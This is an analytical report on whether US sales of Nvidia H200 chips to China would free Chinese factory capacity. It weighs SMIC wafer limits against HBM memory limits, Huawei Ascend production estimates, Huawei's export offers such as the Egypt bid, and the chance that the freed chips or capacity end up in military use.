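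These events followed the tightening of American chip controls in October 2023, which Potkin and Zhu say pushed Chinese customers towards domestic accelerators. Reduced foreign supply therefore seems to have led Huawei to make fewer phones, which suggests that more foreign supply could restore some of that production. But a Chinese government programme to expand computing power was also raising demand for Ascends, and worldwide interest in AI would have raised it even without the controls.

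By September 2025 the balance had shifted toward phone chips. Patel and colleagues reported that SMIC gave only a relatively low share of its capacity to Ascend dies, because with poor yields the smaller phone processors made "better business sense". Huawei could accept this partly because it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. This foreign stockpile probably met demand for accelerators while SMIC's lines made phone chips, which is the effect that supporters of the released-capacity argument expect from the H200.

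H200 imports might have a smaller effect now. Patel and colleagues expected memory, rather than SMIC's logic capacity, to limit Ascend production by the end of 2025. They calculated that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced wafers. If they are right, Ascend production is not causing a shortage of wafers for phones, so replacing some Ascends with H200s would do little for phone production.

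Huawei may also not use freed wafers for phones. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for China to make phone processors at SMIC, since Oppo and Xiaomi can order theirs from TSMC. They expect capacity freed at SMIC to go to Huawei's Ascend accelerators or to Cambricon, another Chinese accelerator designer. In that case, the imports would have displaced Huawei's accelerators but not Chinese accelerators as a whole.

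Huawei's commercial interests differ from China's strategic ones, because Huawei itself cannot order phone chips from TSMC. According to CSIS, it sold 240 million phones in 2019 but in early 2023 hoped to sell just 30 million that year. Analysts with ties to its suppliers then said that it expected to sell 60 million in 2024, mostly or entirely with SMIC processors. If Huawei is trying to rebuild its phone business, it might well want the wafers for phones, unless the government told it to make accelerators.

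### Accelerators for export

Huawei has offered Ascend chips abroad several times, in small quantities. In 2025 it offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand chips, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). It offered only its second-best model because it was making too few 910Cs.

In May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister said that Huawei's Ascend chips would power a national AI programme. Her office later retracted the remarks, and Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascends in the country. Meanwhile, Trump's adviser David Sacks had shared reports of the speech as a reason to repeal the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to much of the world. In June 2026, Huawei's cloud chief for Latin America said that the company was considering deploying Ascends there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering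 deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

The most detailed offer is Huawei's August 2026 bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government. Huawei proposed sending 1,408 of its top Ascend 950-series chips for training and another 600 chips for inference, which could be the same model or the older 910B. Stan estimates that the whole order is equivalent to a few hundred leading Nvidia chips and says it would be the first confirmed Ascend export. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo in September and agreed to expand cooperation on AI, but the biggest technology deal went to Washington (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*).

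These offers coincided with a shortage in China. In September 2026, Huawei could not make enough chips to meet domestic demand, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei had recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. It was also leading a government-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. The 2,008 chips offered to Egypt would have been about 1.3 percent of that number.

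Imports of American chips do not explain the offers either. On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" of H200s to China, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). When Huawei bid in Egypt the next month, China had received too few American accelerators to relieve its shortage.

China could supply 2,000 chips to Egypt during a shortage, which partly weakens McGuire's view that it was unlikely to send scarce domestic chips to overseas data centres without more imports. His argument is stronger for large exports. He calculated that the 35,000 Nvidia GB300s the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 were equivalent to about half of Huawei's Chinese production that year, even on generous assumptions. A Huawei deal of that size would noticeably reduce supply to its Chinese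 customers.

In IFP's worst case, H200 imports exceed Chinese demand, and Chinese cloud companies use the leftover computing power to serve foreign customers. McGuire's scenario requires only that imports reduce what China gives up by exporting, which could happen well before Chinese demand is met.

Nvidia has made nearly the opposite prediction. In a document reviewed by The Wire China, the company told the US government that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", and that Huawei's production and sales would soar if Nvidia stayed out of China. Lennart Heim replied that Huawei had "no way right now" to meet global demand, and that its need for millions of TSMC dies showed how little Huawei could make itself.

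The two predictions can both be right if they apply to different years. Imports could soon free more Ascends for export, and a closed Chinese market could help Huawei build the capacity to export many more later. The offers of 2025 and 2026 are too small to test either prediction. Huawei sought foreign buyers while the H200 was largely absent from China, which fits Nvidia's prediction, but the offers also show that Huawei had few chips to spare.

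Since 30 November 2026, foreign customers have also been able to rent clusters of Ascend 950s through Huawei's cloud service, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Chinese customers gained access two months earlier. Renting is more flexible for Huawei than selling because it can reassign the chips to Chinese users when a foreign contract ends. If the chips are in data centres in China, shipping records would not show these exports.

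### Military chips

China does not publish how many chips its armed forces buy or which processes are used to make them. Makers of missiles, radar and radios generally favour older chips with a long record of reliability. Factories can make these on lines that never produce accelerators, so freeing 7 nm capacity would not do much to increase their supply.

Some newer systems, such as drones that process images on board, may need 7 nm chips, but probably far fewer than the phone industry does. An order for 100,000 dies the size of the phone processor in the table would take 215 to 300 wafers. That is less than 1 percent of the 45,000 advanced wafers that Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC could process each month by the end of 2025. The government could easily obtain that share by giving the military priority.

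In 2023, CSIS warned that SMIC's advanced capabilities "will inevitably be made available to the Chinese military". The warning is about SMIC's ability to make 7 nm chips at all, which it has whether or not China imports accelerators. That is a reason to restrict chipmaking equipment, but it gives little support to the claim that selling H200s would free factories to make military chips.

The armed forces could use far more silicon if they trained or ran large AI models, but that would require accelerators, which they can also get directly. Tech Wire Asia (2024) reports that universities accused of military ties bought Nvidia's A100 after the United States had restricted it. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought six, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China bought one. Feith cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the Chinese military had bought servers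 from the American company Super Micro.

FDD argues that even limited H200 sales will help the Chinese military, because the H200 is better than any Chinese chip. This argument is about military use of the American chips themselves, so it does not depend on what Chinese factories do.

### Moving finished chips

Imports can change who gets Ascend chips even if SMIC makes as many as before. When Alibaba buys H200s and drops an order for Ascends, Huawei can sell those Ascends to a ministry, a military laboratory or a foreign government. No wafers move to a different use, and *d* stays at zero.

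The imaginary country from the earlier sections makes 60,000 accelerators a year, each worth half an H100-equivalent. Private companies use 50,000 of them and state bodies use 10,000. The country then imports 10,000 H100-equivalents, all for the companies, which give up 20,000 domestic chips. State bodies can then get 30,000 domestic chips, three times as many as before, though the factories still make 60,000.

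This kind of substitution gets around the limits on who may buy American chips. Nvidia says it offers chips in China to commercial users whom the US government has vetted, according to The Wire China. But an American licence for an H200 does not restrict who can use the Ascend chip that its buyer no longer needs. The Chinese government also has reasons to prefer splitting the chips this way, since it wants domestic chips in sensitive systems and China's leading developers want Nvidia's.

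How much the Chinese armed forces would gain from imports depends on their priority for domestic chips. If the government already gives them first call on Ascends, they have the chips they want, and imports help a lower-priority buyer, perhaps a provincial data centre or a small company. They would gain most if the government had been holding back their orders so that companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek could compete. It is not publicly known which is the case.

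If the chips released in this way go abroad, China's own gain in computing power is smaller. Let *x* be the computing power of the additional exports as a share of *M*, the computing power of the imports. With *s* as the share of imports that replaces smuggled or rented American chips, the net gain available to users in China is

(1 − *d* − *s* − *x*)*M*.

If *x* is 0.2, a fifth of the benefit goes to foreign users. The United States might still object, because the exports could win customers from American cloud companies or give China influence over those users' governments.

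### What a sold-out company can release

IFP argues that Chinese output falls far short of demand, which is also the main objection to the released-capacity argument. If other customers buy every Ascend chip that Alibaba turns down, SMIC has no reason to free any wafers for phones.

The objection is strong if the only question is whether Huawei has unsold accelerators, but a company that is sold out of two products can still choose which one gets more capacity. Huawei was short of both phones and Ascend accelerators in early 2024, and it moved capacity to Ascends. According to CSIS, it had made similar choices after 2020, when it sold its Honor phone brand and a server business and saved its stockpiled chips for network equipment and premium phones.

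Imports could change how Huawei divides its wafers between phones and accelerators by changing prices. Customers who can get H200s will pay less for Ascends, which makes a wafer of phone processors relatively more profitable. With H200s scarce in 2026, the price of the Ascend 950DT rose by 60 percent, which gave Huawei more reason to make accelerators. This effect requires logic wafers to be scarce. If memory limits Ascend output, Huawei can already use the spare logic wafers for phones, and a change in the Ascend's price will free few more.

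The Chinese government may also export accelerators during a shortage to gain influence. A data centre in Egypt would tie the Egyptian government to Chinese hardware and software for years. According to Stan, it would also show other buyers that foreign demand exists and that Huawei can supply it. These benefits may justify exporting a few thousand chips, even while Chinese companies are waiting for them.

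This answers the objection, but it also weakens the case that imports are responsible for the exports. A government willing to export during a shortage does not need American chips to begin. With imports, though, each additional export would leave a smaller gap at home. The difference is slight for an offer the size of Egypt's, but it would matter if China tried to match the American sales planned for the Gulf.

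## Which input limits Chinese production

What imports could free depends on which input limits Chinese output. Replacing an Ascend chip with an import helps phone production only if the wafers it would have used are scarce. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI, who have modelled the supply chain, treat HBM as the scarcer input, while some trade reporting in 2026 has instead stressed the queue for SMIC's wafers.

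### The case for memory

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafer starts per month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative and thought Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reports the bank's estimate that a wafer has room for 78 dies of the kind used in the Ascend 910C, and that 30 percent of them would work at the end of 2025. At that rate, 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 5.6 million working dies a year, enough for 2.8 million 910Cs at two dies each.

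Chinese memory makers could supply enough HBM for only a fraction of that number. Each 910C needs eight HBM stacks, and Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. IFP cites a similar projection of 2.2 million stacks, up from 40,000 in 2025. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. That request is consistent with a memory shortage, though Beijing may also have asked for what it thought Washington might grant.

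Foreign memory postponed the shortage. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese companies acquired about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls of December 2024 took full effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million stacks left from this stockpile at the start of 2026, enough to equip 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 could equip another 150,000. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and that a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging. On those assumptions, production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million stacks. Epoch AI models the stockpile as running out during 2026.

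The smuggling figure is much less certain. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung parts, and calls its estimate highly speculative. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes one route that would be hard to measure, in which some HBM enters China in partly assembled modules and companies there remove it and repackage it with Chinese logic dies.

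### Epoch AI's model of domestic memory

Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It starts from SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and that this share falls to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese designers expand. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller maker, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei. Epoch AI then applies yields to convert wafers into stacks, and stacks into finished chips.

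Epoch AI says its 2026 estimate falls by a factor of four when it counts the gradual expansion of CXMT's HBM lines and the lag between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. It allows five months for that lag, so most of the chips finished in 2026 depend on wafers started by July. If the lines expand steadily, they start about 86,000 wafers between January and July, compared with 360,000 in a full year at the December rate.

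In the model, Huawei produces 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. By 2028, its output using domestic HBM reaches just under 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Its lead in computing power falls less, from about 200 times to 100 times, because its newer chips do more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory.

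Epoch AI assumes that memory is the binding input, so these results do not show that it is. Epoch AI notes that its figures are upper limits if logic or packaging runs out first. The model does suggest that the 2025 projections of Chinese HBM were too high. Each 950DT in the 2026 estimate has four stacks of HBM, so Huawei needs 960,000 stacks. Given the shares above, CXMT would make about 1.1 million usable stacks, half the 2.2 million that IFP cited.

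CXMT's low HBM output is partly a technical problem. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35 percent of its dies for eight-layer HBM3 work and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. The low output is also a commercial choice. Only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 monthly wafers went to HBM at the end of 2025. Ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and, during a worldwide memory shortage, earns higher margins. CXMT's prospectus for its stock-market listing does not mention HBM.

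The Chinese government could therefore ease the HBM shortage by making CXMT shift more production from ordinary memory to HBM, and Wang and colleagues already include some government pressure in their forecast. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) puts the shift to HBM at about 60,000 wafers a month, twice what Wang and colleagues estimate for the end of 2026. The lower figure has better support because Wang and colleagues checked it against CXMT's filings, in which ordinary memory made up about 99 percent of 2025 revenue.

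News reports in 2026 mostly described delays. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers were delaying CXMT's mass production. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had postponed HBM3 to the second half of the year. In September, CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reported that Chinese designers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent, and linked the increase to the cost of memory.

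Downing (2026) writes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was nevertheless shipping accelerators with its own brand of HBM, without naming the manufacturer. If Downing is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with domestic HBM may be too high for 2026. The unnamed supplier could be foreign, in which case Huawei's sales would be weak evidence about Chinese memory production.

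### The case for logic

In July 2026, Liang and Li wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's 7nm capacity was a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. They were comparing manufacturing with design, so this does not contradict the view that memory is scarcer still.

Low yields are the main reason logic might be scarcer than the wafer counts suggest. IFP cites two reports that put Ascend yields between 5 and 20 percent. According to Zafar, Morgan Stanley estimates that yields will rise from 30 percent at the end of 2025 to 70 percent by 2027. Tom's Hardware puts the yield of Cambricon's chips at SMIC at about 20 percent. Some of this variation may come from what each source counts as a failure. The Cambricon figure counts dies that miss their speed or voltage targets as failures, though some of them could still go into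 cheaper products.

China might produce more logic dies than it has HBM for, even at a poor yield. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to use 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025, enough for 6.6 million dies a year before yield losses. CXMT's projected 2.2 million HBM stacks would equip 275,000 Ascend 910C chips, which contain 550,000 logic dies. Logic would be the tighter limit only if its yield fell below about 8 percent.

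If Huawei also has foreign HBM for the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026, it needs 1.4 million dies in all, and the threshold yield rises to about 22 percent, which is within the range of published yields. SMIC could lower the threshold again by using more wafers for Ascends, if it has them.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity also disagree. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a plan to increase 7 and 5 nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of about 20,000, less than half of the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated for the end of 2025. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* supports the higher number, citing CSIS sources who said SMIC aimed to make 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by then. If SMIC can make only 20,000 wafers a month, large-scale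 Ascend production could use all of that capacity, and Huawei would have to choose between accelerators and phones, as it did in early 2024.

New capacity also takes a long time to produce chips. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascends, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Ascends finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers started between about May 2025 and April 2026, before most of the 2026 expansion. The longer production time does not by itself reduce the number of wafers that a full line completes each month.

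SMIC's financial results show strong demand but do not report its advanced production lines separately. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. In November, its co-chief executive said orders for AI-related chips had grown faster than expected, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. The examples given were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which foundries generally make on older processes.

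The most specific claim of a wafer shortage comes from an opinion article, TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. It puts 2026 demand for Chinese AI chips at 4.2 million and supply from SMIC's N+2 process at 2.6 million. It gives Huawei's share of the capacity as 43 percent, but equates that share with 15,000 of 70,000 monthly wafers, which is 21 percent. Its supply figure also implies only about three accelerators per wafer, whereas a 30 percent yield would give nearly twelve 910Cs.

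Huawei's Ascend 950PR is better evidence that inputs other than HBM can limit Chinese production. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's planned output of the chip would not meet demand and that its price had risen by about 20 percent. The chip probably uses ordinary memory instead of HBM, so a lack of HBM probably does not explain the shortfall. The cause might be too few wafers or low yields at SMIC, limited packaging capacity, or the worldwide shortage of ordinary DRAM.

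### New factories and packaging

Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, who cite reports that its plants could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips in China when they wrote. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that two plants dedicated to Huawei were still being added and that their ownership was unclear.

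A second Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, has reportedly begun making 7 nm-class chips. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* cites a Reuters report that Hua Hong would reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong on government orders, according to Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026). If Hua Hong's wafers also take eight months to become finished accelerators, those it starts in late 2026 will not add to supply until mid-2027.

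Yields on N+3, SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process, will affect how much these expansions matter. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 works for phone processors but would give low yields on the much larger dies of data-centre chips. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* argues that designers could get reasonable yields by joining smaller dies with advanced packaging. Huawei took this approach with the Ascend 950.

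Smaller dies reduce the demands on the foundry but increase those on packaging. *China's AI chips hit three walls* (Li, 2026) describes Chinese designers as competing on memory, packaging and the links between chips as well as on process nodes. Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience, and Wang and colleagues say that export controls restrict packaging less than other stages. However, Epoch AI does not model China's packaging capacity, so its results cannot rule out a packaging shortage.

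### Different dates, firms and products

The two accounts partly describe different periods. While Huawei had a large stockpile of foreign HBM, SMIC's poor yields could limit production, as they did in early 2024. As the stockpile runs out, memory becomes the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects HBM to become less scarce by 2028, and notes that Huawei could then put more logic with each gigabyte of memory, which could shift the shortage to SMIC's wafers.

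The limiting input can also differ between firms. Huawei probably gets most of China's HBM and has a strong claim on SMIC's lines. A smaller designer may have to wait for wafers even if memory limits China's total production. That wait does not show that Huawei would make more Ascends if it had more wafers.

In 2026, HBM will probably be the input that limits production of the Ascends that use it. Logic is more likely to be the limit for chips with ordinary memory and for designers with little access to SMIC. It is also more likely to limit Huawei's HBM chips if SMIC's capacity is closer to 20,000 wafers a month than to 60,000.

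### What 200,000 imported H200s would release

Suppose China imports 200,000 H200s and they fully displace Ascend 910Cs. An H200 has 1.32 times the processing power of a 910C, so Huawei makes 264,000 fewer 910Cs. Each 910C has two logic dies, so Huawei needs 528,000 fewer working dies.

The number of wafers this frees depends on the yield. The table assumes 80 candidate dies per wafer and compares the result with a year's production on lines of two sizes.

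| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers freed | Share of a 60,000-a-month line | Share of a 20,000-a-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 10 | 52,800 | 7% | 22% |
| 30% | 24 | 22,000 | 3% | 9% |
| 70% | 56 | 9,400 | 1% | 4% |

The 12.5 percent yield is the average IFP uses, and the other two are Morgan Stanley's estimates for 2025 and 2027. Higher yields reduce the number of wafers that imports could free, because each accelerator then needs less of the line's capacity.

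The amount of memory the imports release does not depend on the logic yield. At eight stacks each, the 264,000 chips would have used 2.1 million stacks. That is close to CXMT's projected output of 2.2 million for 2026, and almost twice the amount implied by Epoch AI's newer model. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, the imports release 25 percent more dies and memory.

These imports would therefore mainly free high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can go into other accelerators but not phones. Cambricon, for example, might buy the HBM that Huawei no longer needed, but making logic dies to go with it would use some or all of the freed wafers.

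The wafers could still matter to Huawei's phone business. The Kirin 9020 phone processor has a die of 137 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, so a wafer has room for about 460. The defect density that gives a 30 percent yield for the 910C's dies would give about 78 percent for the Kirin's. The 22,000 freed wafers could therefore produce nearly 8 million phone processors, a substantial addition for a company that expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024. The extra processors would increase phone production only if Huawei was short of them and SMIC had no other spare wafers.

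The result also depends on where the HBM comes from. In 2026, Huawei's 910Cs mostly use foreign stacks that it already has or that others have smuggled in. As with the stockpiled TSMC dies, importing chips to replace those 910Cs would leave the stacks in storage and free no Chinese factory. Huawei could use the stacks to make the same 910Cs a year later, so the imports would only delay production.

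If the displaced accelerators would have used new Chinese HBM, CXMT could make ordinary DRAM instead. The 2.1 million stacks hold about 34 million gigabytes, assuming 16 gigabytes each. Ordinary DRAM yields three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, so the same capacity could produce about 100 million gigabytes of it, enough for 6 million phones with 16 gigabytes each. Huawei could use this memory in its phones, since Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some of its Mate 80 Pro Max phones. At 2026 prices, CXMT would probably earn more by switching.

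### If wafers are scarce or accelerators use ordinary memory

If logic limits production, the 22,000 wafers that imports free up are valuable even though they are a small share of SMIC's capacity, while the freed HBM would only add to a surplus. SMIC could give the wafers to Huawei's phone business or to one of the accelerator designers in its queue. Designers with memory in stock could use them at once, so imports might increase Cambricon's output as much as Huawei's phone sales. SMIC's production times are long, so the extra chips would appear most of a year after Huawei cut its orders.

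The result also changes if the H200s displace newer Ascends. One H200 has about the same rated arithmetic performance as two Ascend 950s, so 200,000 H200s would displace about 400,000 Ascend 950s. The table uses the same defect density as the 30 percent case, which gives the 950's smaller dies a yield of about 48 percent.

| Inputs released by 200,000 H200s | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 950PR |
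|---|---|---|---|
| Chips no longer made | 264,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Logic dies | 528,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Logic wafers | 22,000 | 11,500 | 11,500 |
| HBM stacks | 2.1 million | 1.6 million | 0 |
| Ordinary memory (gigabytes) | 0 | 0 | 51 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, including those with smuggled HBM, so full displacement of the 950DT is impossible that year on its estimates. The result for the 950PR is nearly the opposite of the result for the 910C. Displacing the 950PR would release no HBM, but phones could use most of what it did release. SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3, the process it also uses for the Kirin 9030, Huawei's newer phone processor. The 11,500 wafers would be enough for about 4 million of those processors, and the memory would be enough for about 3 million phones with 16 gigabytes each. If Huawei designed the 950PR's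 memory modules specially for accelerators, it could not put finished modules into phones, but CXMT could make phone memory on the same wafers.

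## How many accelerators China produces

Imports can only replace chips that China would otherwise have made, so domestic output limits how much production capacity imports can free up. The 264,000 Ascend 910Cs in the example above would be most of Huawei's 2026 production on the lowest published estimate and less than a tenth on the highest. Even for 2025, the estimates differ by a factor of four.

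### The published estimates

The lowest figure for 2025 came from Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department. He told Congress on 12 June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later, Patel and colleagues said that number was far too low. They estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the older 910B, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs.

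Also in September 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans gave Bloomberg lower numbers. They said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level, and 100,000 of a successor chip (Bloomberg, carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*).

In December 2025, McGuire estimated that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026 in a median case, and twice as many in a high case. He meant the high case to exceed what most analysts believed, but its 800,000 chips for 2025 almost exactly match the estimate that Patel and colleagues had already published. McGuire attributes a much lower estimate to their firm, SemiAnalysis, of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. He may have been thinking of their 2026 projection of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs if Huawei had only Chinese HBM.

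White House officials apparently used a far higher number when they decided to approve the H200. According to a news report quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), they considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The committee doubted that China could make the 910C at scale without foreign parts.

In March 2026, two insiders told Reuters that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips that year, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's total Ascend output at 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026.

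| Source | Date | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, in Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | Ascend production capacity | – | 200,000 or fewer | – | Government assessment |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Finished Ascends | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM only | Model of die and memory supply |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | Finished 910Cs and a successor | – | About 300,000 | 700,000 | Insiders' account of plans |
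| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | Ascend dies | – | Up to 1 million | Up to 1.6 million | Insiders' account of plans |
| White House officials, in the letter from the House Select Committee on China | December 2025 | 910C production capacity | – | – | "A few million" | Government estimate |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | Finished Ascends | – | 400,000 | 1 million | High end of public estimates |
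| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | Finished Ascends | – | 800,000 | 2 million | Double the median case |
| Reuters, in RTHK | March 2026 | 950PRs only | – | – | 750,000 | Insiders' account of plans |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Finished Ascends | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Model of memory supply |

Huawei's statements in autumn 2026 did little to narrow the range. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand. In October, *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026) reported that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said Ascends were outselling Nvidia's chips in China. Nvidia was selling very little there, so that would be true at almost any level of Huawei output.

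### Dies, chips and plans

Some of the disagreement comes from counting dies instead of finished chips. Bloomberg's 2026 numbers work out to 1.6 million dies for 700,000 chips, with two dies in each of the 600,000 910Cs and four in each of the 100,000 successor chips its sources described. The Ascend 950 that Huawei actually released has two compute dies, so the same supply of dies would now make a different number of chips.

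Dies and chips are easy to confuse. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC would produce 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs in 2025, many of them unfinished for lack of HBM. If these figures count whole chips, SMIC would make nearly 2.5 million dies, because a 910B has one die and a 910C has two. McGuire interpreted the figures as a total of 1.5 million dies. His interpretation fits better with another estimate by Patel and colleagues, that unlimited HBM would have raised Huawei's 2025 output only to 1.175 million chips.

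The estimates for 2025 differ even when both are counted in dies. The chips Patel and colleagues counted for that year would contain about 1.46 million dies, while Bloomberg's sources gave at most 1 million. The Bloomberg figure also includes dies already in inventory and reflects Huawei's yield forecasts, so it does not measure what SMIC produced that year.

The government's number may cover only the chips that Chinese factories could make by themselves, rather than all the chips Huawei could ship. Kessler said that Huawei's "production capacity" for 2025 was at or below 200,000 chips, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. If he meant domestic production alone, Huawei could have shipped several times as many by using foreign dies. But Patel and colleagues also disputed the number as a measure of domestic capacity, because they thought SMIC could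 make far more dies than that.

Huawei's AI chip revenue, $7.5 billion in 2025 and an expected $12 billion in 2026, provides a rough check on how many chips it sold. If Huawei sold only 200,000 chips in 2025, its revenue per chip was $37,500, close to the $40,000 price Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. If it sold 805,000, its revenue per chip was about $9,300. The higher count is more plausible because Reuters' sources put the price of a 950PR at 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. This check is imprecise because some of the revenue may come from servers and networking equipment sold with the chips, and chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud generate no sales revenue.

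Dividing Huawei's revenue forecast for 2026 by shipments gives $8,000 a chip if it ships 1.5 million. That is plausible if half the chips sell for about $7,000 and the rest sell for more. Huawei based the forecast on orders it had received by the spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, so the forecast isn't evidence that Huawei could fill them.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is close to that of Patel and colleagues, but this agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both estimates start from 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks, and Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for Chinese memory production, so an error in either input would affect both.

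### The dies from TSMC

Huawei got much of its logic silicon for these years from TSMC through front companies. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through one of them, Sophgo.

The scheme came to light in October 2024, when the teardown firm TechInsights examined a Huawei Ascend 910B processor. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024), Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC identical to the one in the Huawei processor, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

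Estimates of the number of foreign-made dies grew as more evidence appeared. In 2024, SemiAnalysis described the foreign supply as "relatively low volume" and thought that SMIC had made most of the 910B's dies, using tens of thousands of wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites a later CSIS estimate of more than 2 million. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, put the number above 2.9 million and said that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without those dies.

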